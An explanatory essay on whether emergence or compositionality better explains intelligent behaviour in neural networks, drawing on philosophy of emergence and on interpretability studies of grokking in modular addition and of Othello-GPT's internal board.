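# Emergence and Compositionality as Explanations of Intelligent Behaviour in AI

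## What the two accounts claim

Emergence and compositionality are two explanations of how a system made of simple parts can behave intelligently. In an explanation by emergence, the behaviour comes from the interaction of a great many parts, belongs to the whole, and could not have been discovered by examining the parts one at a time. In an explanation by composition, the behaviour comes from identifiable components, each doing the same job wherever it appears, and from the ways the system combines them. British philosophers argued about emergence in the 1920s, and the principle of compositionality goes back to the logic of Gottlob Frege. Researchers now debate which account better explains artificial neural networks, because engineers design the training procedure but then have to find out what the trained network can do, and how.

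Most of the networks at issue are transformers, a design from 2017 that underlies ChatGPT and nearly all other large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes how a head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The better one position's query matches another position's key, the more of the other position's value the first position receives. In symbols, the head computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, d is the length of a key vector, and softmax turns each row of match scores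 into positive weights that sum to one. After attention, a small network processes each position separately.

The numbers in all these matrices are the model's parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Engineers do not choose their values, which are random when training begins. The model predicts the next token in a text, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After repeating this many times over a very large body of text, developers usually train the model further through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. RL strengthens outputs that earn a reward, such as a correct final answer to a mathematics problem. No one specifies what a given attention head should do at any stage.

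### Strong and weak emergence

The slogan of the modern discussion of emergence, "more is different", is the title of a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. McKenzie (2025) builds on this idea in *Emergence*, a review that covers fields from physics to sociology, and defines a property of a whole as emergent if none of the parts has it. For example, a piece of gold is shiny even though its individual atoms are not. Graphite and diamond consist of the same carbon atoms, but graphite is soft and black while diamond is hard and transparent. This definition is clear but very broad. Chalmers (2002) observed in *Varieties of Emergence* that even filing cabinets and decks of cards meet it. Most writers therefore add a condition about what someone could work out from the parts, but they disagree about how strict it should be.

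In the strict version, strong emergence, a property does not follow, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts and their interactions. Chalmers gave this definition in 2002 and repeated it in a 2006 chapter. The philosopher C. D. Broad had described a similar idea in 1925, writing that the features of certain wholes "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from full knowledge of their components (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*). Broad added that the components nevertheless fix those features completely. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case, because a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. If he is right, physics needs extra basic laws that tie experience to matter. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, found the idea "uncomfortably like magic"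 and noted that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, by then about twenty-five years old.

Strong emergence is not needed to explain what AI systems do. A trained network is a program whose parameters are all stored in a file. Anyone with the file, the input and enough computing power can run the program and derive the output, so the output follows from the parts. Chalmers himself listed neural networks among the systems whose high-level properties one can deduce from the low-level ones, perhaps with great difficulty. Whether such a system could have experiences is a separate question.

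That leaves weak emergence, which Bedau defines carefully. Suppose a system has small parts, a rule that determines how their states change from one moment to the next, and a large-scale property P that consists of nothing over and above those states. P is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions (the starting state, plus any inputs or chance events), but only by simulation. This means stepping through every intermediate state, so the work grows with how far ahead one wants to predict. The position of a single planet around a star is not weakly emergent, because a formula gives it directly for any future date.

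Bedau meant weak emergence as a fact about the system and its derivations, so even a calculator of unlimited speed would still have to simulate the system. Chalmers used the term more loosely, for anything unexpected given the low-level rules. That makes weak emergence a fact about the observer, and a property stops being weakly emergent as soon as somebody explains it. Neither version quite works for AI. Surprise is too easy a test to meet, and nobody has proved of any large language model that no shortcut to its behaviour exists. The usable notion lies between the two. A property is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions but in practice people can find it only by simulating or observing the whole.

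Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* adds the requirement that the large-scale states be compressible, meaning that they can be described much more briefly than by listing all the parts. This excludes cases like television static, which may also be impossible to derive except by running the process that makes it, but which few would call emergent order.

### The dispute over neural networks

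Machine-learning researchers use "emergence" in a different sense. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. A plainer term is "jump in ability", which means that an ability is absent in smaller models, or earlier in training, and then appears over a short range of scale or training. This describes a curve on a graph and leaves open what happens inside the model.

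Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that such curves have little to do with emergence. They require a coarse-grained variable, a summary quantity that predicts a system's behaviour without tracking its smallest parts. In a fluid, for example, one could in principle follow the position and momentum of every molecule, but an engineer can forecast the flow from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. The bulk quantities "screen off" the molecules, meaning that adding all the microscopic detail would not improve the forecast. They read Anderson's "different" as referring to new variables with laws of their own, which does not require a sudden change. A sudden change can also happen without emergence. A computer program that lacks its final control loop fails until somebody adds the loop, but nobody would call its abrupt success emergence.

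They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold before anyone uses the word "emergence". The conditions are that adding more parts leads to a new internal organisation, that the system passes through something like a phase transition, that it forms and uses compressed internal representations, that it acquires a new internal "alphabet" of basic elements, and that abilities gained on one task carry over to others. Four of the five concern the system's internal workings, or at least its organisation, so benchmark scores alone cannot show whether they hold.

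Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two ways complex behaviour can arise. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple and nearly identical elements organise themselves by simple rules. A quartz crystal is piezoelectric (it produces a voltage under pressure) because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nobody designed or selected the atoms for that. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system takes its structure from a rich environment, as brains and economies do. Language models clearly belong in this second group, since training adjusts every parameter individually to fit a vast body of human text. The more of the world's structure the text already contains, the less remarkable it is to find that structure in the model's output. A claim that such a system shows emergence has to name both the local mechanism and the global property. In flocking, for example, the mechanism is three rules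 of movement for each bird, and the global property is the flock's ability to steer around obstacles.

The distinction exposes a difficulty in an account of emergence that Chalmers proposed in 1990. He described emergence as complex, interesting function that comes from combining simple mechanisms in simple ways. A COBOL business program fails that test because programmers put all the complexity into its organisation, whereas a neural network seemed to him to pass. But a trained network's organisation is hardly simple, because training stores an enormous amount of information in its connections. In that respect, the network looks more like the COBOL program than like a crystal.

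Krakauer and colleagues judge the evidence for emergence in language models by these standards and find it suggestive but incomplete, even for Othello-GPT, a small network that appears to have formed an internal model of a game board. They add that emergent abilities would still not amount to emergent intelligence. Calculators, for example, have outperformed people at arithmetic for a century but are not considered intelligent. Krakauer and colleagues reserve the term "emergent intelligence" for systems that solve many problems with a few compact, reusable ideas.

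In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) takes the opposite view, that the abilities of deep networks are emergent in the full sense familiar from physics and biology. He also objects to defining emergence by jumps. If engineers had only ever built very large models, he remarks, nobody would have seen an ability appear with scale, but its causes would have been the same. He argues instead from the nature of the system, in which each artificial neuron does trivial arithmetic and no single neuron or layer has an ability such as recognising a cat. There is no analytical way to derive the model's abilities from the activity of its neurons, or the reverse, so he calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible". As evidence, he points to how sensitive the networks are. In one experiment he cites, changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion altered the outcome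 of training as much as drawing all the weights afresh.

The sensitivity result is striking, but it supports a narrower claim than the conclusion. It makes it practically impossible to predict from the starting weights which network training will produce, but researchers can still take the finished network apart. Likewise, the step from "no single neuron has the ability" to "no analysis of the parts yields it" ignores everything between a neuron and a whole model. Havlík himself describes image networks whose early layers detect simple boundaries and whose later layers assemble them into structures and then objects, which is a clear example of composition. He argues that even a detailed mechanistic account would not let anyone deduce a network's power to generalise from what each neuron does. That may well be true. If so, the result is weak emergence, and Havlík in fact relies on Bedau's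 definition here. Krakauer and colleagues set a stricter standard, which has the practical advantage that researchers can look for a coarse-grained variable.

### Compositionality

The principle of compositionality, which comes from semantics, is that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. It explains why people understand sentences that are new to them. Russin and colleagues recount that Frege's name became attached to the principle although he never quite stated it, and that researchers began to treat it as a hypothesis about what goes on in speakers' heads only after Noam Chomsky's work in the 1950s and 1960s.

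A toy language devised by the philosopher Gareth Evans shows what that hypothesis adds. Its ten names and ten predicates form a hundred sentences of the form "a is F". One speaker knows the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another has memorised the hundred meanings separately. Nobody could tell them apart on those hundred sentences. But if both are taught a sentence with a new name, "z is F", only the first will immediately understand "z is G". Evans thought the speakers could also be told apart by inspecting their internal states.

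Compositional behaviour is success on new combinations of familiar elements, whatever happens inside the system. A compositional representation is an internal state with parts that stand for the elements and stay the same across combinations. A compositional mechanism is an internal process that computes the parts of a task separately and combines the results.

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, complain that machine-learning research habitually tests behaviour and then draws conclusions about representation. They give an example from animal psychology, in which experimenters showed animals a pair of items, either the same or different, and asked them to choose another pair with the same relation. Some species succeeded and appeared to grasp sameness, but later experiments showed that they were responding to the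 amount of variety in the display. It can also be a mistake to infer poor representations from failure, because a system with well-structured representations may still fail due to a later stage of processing. Tests of behaviour also vary in strength. On Robert Hadley's scale, a weakly systematic learner can handle new sentences as long as each word is in a grammatical position it occupied in training, while a strongly systematic learner can handle words in positions they never occupied in training.

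Outside language, the classic statement of how parts make wholes is Herbert Simon's 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. Simon argued that most complex systems are nearly decomposable: they consist of subsystems that interact strongly within themselves and weakly, but not negligibly, with one another. His example is a building with well-insulated walls between its rooms and flimsy partitions between the cubicles inside each room. Each room settles to its own temperature within hours, and the rooms even out over days. An observer can therefore study each room by itself in the short run, and in the long run only its average temperature affects the others. That average is a coarse-grained variable in the sense of Krakauer and colleagues. McKenzie makes a related point from physics, that the most productive step is often to find a middle scale at which new, weakly interacting units appear.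 Modules of this kind can be products of emergence, which suggests that the two accounts need not exclude each other.

### The argument from systematicity

The two accounts clashed in 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by networks of simple units. They pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. The obvious explanation is that both thoughts have the same constituents in different roles, and that the mind operates on that structure. They argued that a network of simple units has no such constituents, so its ability to handle one sentence is independent of its ability to handle the other, and it would be a coincidence if it could handle both.

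Russin and colleagues present the argument as a dilemma. If networks fail to reproduce systematic behaviour, they are poor models of human thought. If they succeed, they must have implemented a classical symbol system, so the symbols explain the behaviour and the network is just the hardware.

Paul Smolensky replied in 1990 with a scheme that represents each word and each role as a vector. To encode "John loves Mary", the network multiplies the vector j for John by the vector r₁ for the lover, multiplies m for Mary by r₂ for the beloved, and adds the two resulting grids of numbers, giving j⊗r₁ + m⊗r₂. Swapping the names gives a different grid. If the role vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying the grid by r₁ returns exactly j, so one can always recover who does the loving. Yet John and Mary both contribute to the same numbers, so the grid encodes the sentence's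 structure without the separate symbols for "John" and "Mary" that a classical system would contain.

Others disputed the argument's logic. Hadley pointed out that a programmer could write a classical symbol system that fails at systematicity, so a symbolic architecture does not guarantee it either. David Chalmers argued in 1993 that the attack on networks proves too much. Everyone agrees that a network can implement a symbol system, but such a network also has the features that supposedly make networks unsystematic, and the argument does not exempt it.

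The most thoroughly emergentist reply denies that symbols are the basic units of thought. McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010), in *Letting structure emerge*, compare thought to an anthill, whose elaborate passages form without any ant having a blueprint. Ants move grains of dirt outside when certain gases build up, and the passages are a by-product. On this view, words, syllables and rules are approximate descriptions of what much simpler processes produce, and they fit some cases poorly. Speakers hardly pronounce the "t" in "softly" but pronounce it rather more in "swiftly". "Prefabricate" gets its meaning from its parts, "corner" does not, and "predict" falls somewhere between. A network whose internal patterns are graded in the same way does more than implement a theory of discrete symbols, because it also accounts for the cases that theory gets wrong.

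The first half of the dilemma is less convincing than it once was. Russin and colleagues conclude from a review of recent experiments that modern networks have plausibly met the behavioural challenge. The second half is much harder to dismiss, because settling it requires looking inside a successful network to see whether anything there qualifies as a constituent.

### One grid, two explanations

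John Conway's Game of Life, a standard example in the literature on emergence, is simple enough to illustrate both accounts. The game is an endless grid of square cells, each on or off, and one rule updates all of them at once. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off.

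Here is a pattern of five cells known as the glider, followed through four steps (# marks a cell that is on):

```
start    step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4

.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

At the start, the top cell and the left-hand cell of the bottom row each have only one neighbour that is on, so they turn off. Two cells that were off have exactly three neighbours that are on, so they turn on. Applying the same rule gives the remaining steps. After the fourth step, the original shape is back, one cell further down and one to the right. It will travel across the grid for ever if nothing gets in its way, even though the rule contains nothing about movement and no cell moves.

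Anyone can work out the glider's future with a pencil. The R pentomino, which Bedau uses to illustrate his definition of weak emergence, also begins with five cells, but it spreads outward, throwing off gliders and debris. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits within 51 by 109 cells. As far as anybody knows, the only way to find out whether its growth had a limit was to run it, so the existence of that limit is a weakly emergent fact.

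The glider also works well as a component. Other arrangements of cells emit a steady stream of gliders (glider guns) or absorb any that arrive (eaters). A stream can encode bits, with a glider in a given slot standing for 1 and an empty slot for 0. Two gliders that meet at right angles with the correct timing destroy each other. When a gun's unbroken stream crosses an input stream, a glider gets through only where the input had none, which makes a NOT gate. If the output of the NOT gate for input A then crosses a second input, B, gliders survive on B's line only where both A and B had one, which makes an AND gate. Conway proved that such gates are enough to build a universal computer inside the grid, one that can carry out any algorithm.

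A builder working with gliders can reason like an electronics engineer, choosing components with known behaviour, reusing them, and working out what the circuit will compute. Removing one glider from an input stream changes one bit of the output, as the design predicts. This kind of reasoning doesn't work at the level of cells. If you switch off the top cell of the glider at the start of the sequence above, the other four stop travelling and turn into a motionless ring of six within three steps, which you can only find out by working through the rule. Unlike Conway's circuits, where a builder placed every gun and eater, a trained network has components that nobody placed. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces units as dependable as gliders.

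### Four questions for every case

The dispute becomes tractable once one puts the same questions to particular systems.

1. Can researchers identify the parts independently of the behaviour? A glider has a shape that one can spot anywhere on the grid. If the only way to find "the part that does X" is to collect whatever happens to be active during X, then a claim of composition is close to empty. A failure to find parts favours emergence, though only mildly, since the tools may be to blame.

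2. Does changing a part change the whole as expected? A specific, predicted effect counts strongly for composition. If every change disturbs everything a little, or if the effect depends on the state of all the rest, emergence is the better description.

3. Does the system reuse the parts? Without reuse there is only something like the memorised list of a hundred sentences. Composition earns its explanatory keep when one component serves in many tasks.

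4. Could someone who knew the parts have forecast the whole? If so, composition explains the behaviour in the fullest sense. If people had to run the system to find out, the behaviour is weakly emergent. The forecast has to come from the parts, because people can often predict by extrapolation alone. Bedau notes that anyone who watches enough random grids can state the probability that one will soon produce a glider, without being able to derive it for any particular grid.

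The philosopher Paul Humphreys comes close to treating the answers as support for one account over the other. In *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, he says that the discovery of edge detectors feeding into detectors of combined edges undermines the sense that anything emergent is happening in an image network. In a comment under the same post, he adds that a failure of compositionality is not enough to establish emergence. This seems right, since a system may resist decomposition simply because it is disorganized.

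The Game of Life shows that his first point is too hasty, because a fully compositional mechanism can produce weakly emergent results. For a computer made of gliders, the answer to the first three questions is yes, since every gate is visible, replaceable and reused. Yet it can run programs whose outcome nobody can learn without running them. Because the grid can contain a universal computer, the undecidability of the halting problem applies to it, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever settle down.

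The two accounts conflict only in their more ambitious forms. McClelland and colleagues hold that the units of a compositional description are often misleading and have no real basis in the underlying processes. Answering yes to the first three questions would count against this claim. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that constituents are what explain systematic behaviour. A counterexample would be a network that passed every behavioural test even though the answer to each of the first three questions was no.

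## Two small networks taken apart: modular addition and Othello

When a network is small and the rules of its task are known exactly, researchers can check what they find inside it against those rules. Two such networks, both trained only on examples, have become standard test cases. One adds numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock, and the other predicts legal moves in the board game Othello.

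### Sudden success at addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. Five hours after ten o'clock it is three o'clock, so 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. It took two numbers and an equals sign as input and produced a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7.

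There are 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but still failed on the others, and nothing seemed to change for thousands of passes through the training data. After about 10,000 passes, accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues, who first reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022, called the jump in ability during training grokking.

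The network seemed to have switched from using a memorised list to using a rule, which is the difference between Gareth Evans's two speakers, and researchers could look inside the network to check.

### Numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Adding the two angles gives 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, so 7 + 8 comes to 3 o'clock. Wrapping around past 12 takes no separate step because angles repeat every 360°.

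The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

```
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
```

Here a and b are the numbers and w is the angle per step, which is 30° on the clock. For 7 the cosine is −0.87 and the sine −0.5. For 8 the cosine is −0.5 and the sine −0.87. The first identity then gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point with cosine 0 and sine 1 lies at 90°, which is 3 again.

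In the last step, the network scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which it computes from values it already has. The cosine is largest, at 1, when c is the right answer. On the clock, the right answer, 3, scores 1, its neighbour 4 scores 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are about 3.2° apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network widens this gap by using five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and adding up their scores. The angle per step is k × 360°/113, where the frequency k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. If the circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer one higher about −2, because the five waves peak together only at the right answer.

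### Removing the parts

The frequencies are visible in the network's parameters, without looking at its answers. Nanda and colleagues took the table of vectors that the network assigns to the 113 numbers and broke it down into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. Most of the neurons (433 of 512) closely followed a formula with a single frequency.

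The next test was ablation, which means deleting part of a network's activity to see what depends on it. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. The scores depend on the neurons almost entirely through ten combinations of their activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

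These specific effects follow from the proposed algorithm, so they are strong evidence for composition. But the parts are the frequencies, and each frequency is spread over many neurons. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out how the neurons that share a frequency combine their signals, using a simpler network without attention that adds modulo 23. Each neuron carries one frequency but gives a noisy, biased signal. Within a group, the neurons' phases (the points at which their waves start) are spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel. The researchers compare this to a majority vote.

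No single neuron computes the answer, as Havlík stressed, but He and colleagues could prove mathematically what the neurons compute together. They also made some progress on predicting the trained network from its random starting weights, which seems hopeless given Havlík's sensitivity argument. In a simplified version of training, the frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned in phase wins.

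### What happens before the leap

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could use two measures to track how much of it was present at each point in training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when only those five are removed. Removing five frequencies should barely affect memorised answers, which are spread over all of them, so a rise in excluded loss means the network has begun to rely on the circuit even for sums it had memorised.

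For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorises. Between 1,400 and 9,400, the circuit grows. Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, but the ordinary training and test losses stay flat, so they don't reveal the growth. Test loss drops suddenly only between 9,400 and 14,000, when the network sheds the memorised answers.

The likely cause is weight decay, a standard addition to training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Once the circuit works, it gives the right answers with smaller parameters than memorisation needs, so the memorised solution fades. The networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar pressure. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together, with no delay.

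Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found a more extreme case of hidden progress. He trained small networks to add modulo 97 after replacing 30% of the training answers with wrong ones. The networks averaged 0.40% accuracy on unseen sums, below the roughly 1% expected from guessing, but their weights formed rough waves. Swaroop measured each neuron's frequency and phases, replaced the weights with perfect waves that matched them, and got 95.8% accuracy. As a control, he applied the same procedure to random weights to check that the clean-up was not supplying the algorithm by itself. The result is a strong example of why Vegner and colleagues warned against inferring poor representations from poor behaviour. However, the repair requires knowing the algorithm beforehand, so it would not help anyone looking for an unknown ability.

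The same limitation affects forecasting. Nanda and colleagues defined their measures by studying the finished network, and they say they have no general way to predict when the leap will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, notes that progress measures are typically retrospective.

However, knowledge of the parts has produced some predictions. According to the survey, Varma and colleagues explained grokking in 2023 as competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. They used this explanation to predict two effects, which they then confirmed. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on a much smaller set of examples. In "semi-grokking", the delayed improvement stops at partial accuracy.

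It is harder to explain why training arrives at waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training does not have to find a solution just because it is available, and that earlier work has not fully explained why it does. Anyone who knows the five frequencies can work out the network's answer to any sum. But Nanda and colleagues discovered the trigonometry by examining a trained network, and in that sense the algorithm was weakly emergent from the training procedure.

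### The clock and the pizza

A small change in a network's design can lead to what looks like a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some were standard transformers, and others had constant attention, meaning that the attention weights were the same for every input. The standard transformers seemed to use the method described above, which the paper calls the clock. It requires multiplying cosines and sines, which attention makes possible. The networks with constant attention used a method called the pizza.

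The pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 7 (210°) and 8 (240°) lies at 225°. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 45°. The midpoints of all pairs that sum to 3 lie on this line through the centre, and every other sum has a line of its own. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. That takes averages and absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute.

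The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. As a result, the score for an answer includes an extra factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are:

```
clock:  cos(w(a+b−c))
pizza:  |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))
```

Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle of a network with constant attention. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because each circle works for some sums where the others fail. The standard transformer got 100% right with three.

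Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention set at various points between constant and standard. The transition from pizza to clock was fairly sharp, with some possible hybrids near it. However, only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Others used lines or complicated three-dimensional curves, which they left for later analysis. So even for addition, a list of one network's parts may not describe another network.

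Two papers from 2025 argue that the variety is superficial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. The paper proposes that each frequency similarly narrows down the answer, but with an approximate list, and that the network picks the answer where the lists overlap. This predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and experiments with clock, pizza and simpler networks support the prediction.

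Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and say that the clock does not occur naturally. They examined one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the first-layer activity for a given frequency formed the same flat disc, as expected if the network averages points, whereas a clock's activity would have stayed on the rim. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable on the researchers' measures.

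*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) may complicate this finding. It applies a score that Zhong and colleagues devised to tell the two methods apart by their outputs. Their clock network scored 0.85 and their pizza network 0.17. The newer networks, which add modulo 31, scored between 0.976 and 0.990, so their outputs look very much like a clock's. The paper also reports that a check based only on explained variance can mislead, because the clock's formula accounts for 81% of the variation in an artificial example of the pizza method. The results may be compatible, since the disc finding concerns early activity and the score concerns final outputs.

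The unifying account is convincing as a higher-level description. The networks that researchers have decoded put numbers on circles, use several frequencies and choose the answer on which these agree. Predicting a damaged network's errors still requires knowing which algorithm it uses, because a pizza network reduced to one circle fails when the two numbers being added are opposite each other on that circle, while a clock network does not.

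### An adder inside a larger task

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) tested whether a network would reuse its adder for more than one kind of problem. The two-layer transformer received problems such as c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?, where it had to look up b before adding (the answer is 36). The sums were modulo 59 and contained zero, one or two letters. Exoo and colleagues withheld about 30% of the number pairs in every form of the problem. If 1+3 was excluded, so was c+3 with c=1. They also kept certain letters out of certain positions in the sum.

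The network got 99.4% of the withheld pairs right and 99.6% of the sums with letters in new positions. The second result meets Robert Hadley's standard for strong systematicity.

In the first layer, attention links each number to the letter that stands for it. In the second, attention at the equals sign finds the numbers whose letters appear in the sum and passes them to the neurons, which add them using waves. When Exoo and colleagues isolated this adder and fed it every pair of numbers directly, it got 99.94% of the sums right. The vector that reaches the adder is nearly the same for 3+4 as for b+4 when b is 3. The network therefore uses one adder for both kinds of problem, so its mechanism is compositional as well as its behaviour.

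The network learned to add within the first 5,000 steps and to look up letters soon afterwards. Around step 15,000 it learned one letter in a position that training had excluded. A second run went through the same stages at different times, with a different letter lagging behind. The detailed analysis covers only one run.

Even with an adder, the network failed to master problems with two letters unless they were at least about a fifth as common in training as problems with no letters. But Exoo and colleagues showed mathematically, for a simplified version, that once the adder exists, a single training step on problems with one letter pushes attention towards the correct lookup, so the adder makes the lookup easier to learn.

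### A board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board. A player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs that may have flipped many times. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict the next move from transcripts of games. Each transcript lists the squares played, such as A4, and the network was not given the board or the rules.

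The version that most researchers study has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. It learned from games in which each move was chosen at random from the legal ones, without any strategy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the model's preferred next move was legal in 99.94% of 58,992 positions. There are far too many possible games for memorisation to explain this.

To test whether the network keeps track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the network's internal activity whether a square is black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity, were right 76% to 79% of the time. More flexible probes reached 88% to 98%, but this left doubt about how much the network itself tracked, because a flexible probe might work out part of the board on its own.

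*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, largely removed the doubt by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Linear probes could then read the board much more accurately. This makes sense in hindsight, since the rule for a legal move is the same for both players and depends only on whose turn it is.

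A probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. To test this, Li and colleagues edited the network's activity so that it represented a chosen disc as the other colour, and the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Nanda and colleagues got similar effects just by shifting the activity along the directions their linear probes had found. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites earlier findings that a linear representation of the board appears even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and becomes clearer in deeper networks.

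These features pass the first two tests for parts. Researchers can identify them from the true state of the board, without using the network's predictions, and changing one has the expected effect. However, *How High Is 0.6?* reasonably questions how much probe accuracies show, since a probe could do quite well from a much simpler record that ignores flipped discs, such as who last played on each square and how long ago. After comparing probes with such baselines, it concludes that the case for an internal board is strongest when the labels are relative to the player to move.

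### A board or a bag of rules

An internal board would be a good example of what Krakauer and colleagues call a coarse-grained variable. In Othello, the position and the player to move determine which moves are legal, regardless of the earlier moves. If the network worked the same way, the earlier moves would affect its predictions only through its internal board, and it would make the same predictions for any two games that had reached the same position with the same player to move.

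Lin and colleagues cast doubt on this in a 2024 post titled *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. They found many neurons that each apply a narrow if-then rule to a small region of the board. For example, a rule might treat B4 as empty if it has not come up before A4 in the transcript. Such a rule can be right nearly every time, even though it depends on the order of moves, which is irrelevant to the real game. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) accepts both findings. On its reading, Othello-GPT has an internal board but also relies on brittle heuristics, so the board only partly explains the model's behaviour.

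In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues turned the idea of screening off into a behavioural test. A network should accept the same continuations after two sequences if they lead to the same state, and different continuations if they don't. A transformer trained on New York taxi routes failed even though its directions were almost always valid, and the street map they implied contained impossible roads. In Othello, a network trained on random games did well and one trained on championship games did badly.

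Random games cover a much wider range of positions than expert play, which probably helps. The amount of data may matter too, since the two collections described in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) contain about 23.8 million artificial games and 132,588 championship games. Whether "Othello-GPT" has a world model depends partly on which version of the model is meant.

The board and the rules are compatible. Many narrow rules, each updating a few squares, can together produce a fairly accurate board, which the later layers then use to select legal moves. A programmer would write the flipping rule once and reuse it for every square and direction, but the network's rule about B4 and its neighbours does not apply on the other side of the board. The board is a real part of the network, but the process that produces it is much less compositional than the game itself.

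Anyone who knows the true position can predict that the Othello network's next move will be legal, and will be right more than 99.9% of the time. The errors are harder to foresee. *How High Is 0.6?* found that accuracy falls to 98.67% after a pass, when a player has no legal move and the turn goes back to the opponent. The error rate there is about twenty times the overall rate. Transcripts do not mark passes, so the network has to infer whose turn it is.

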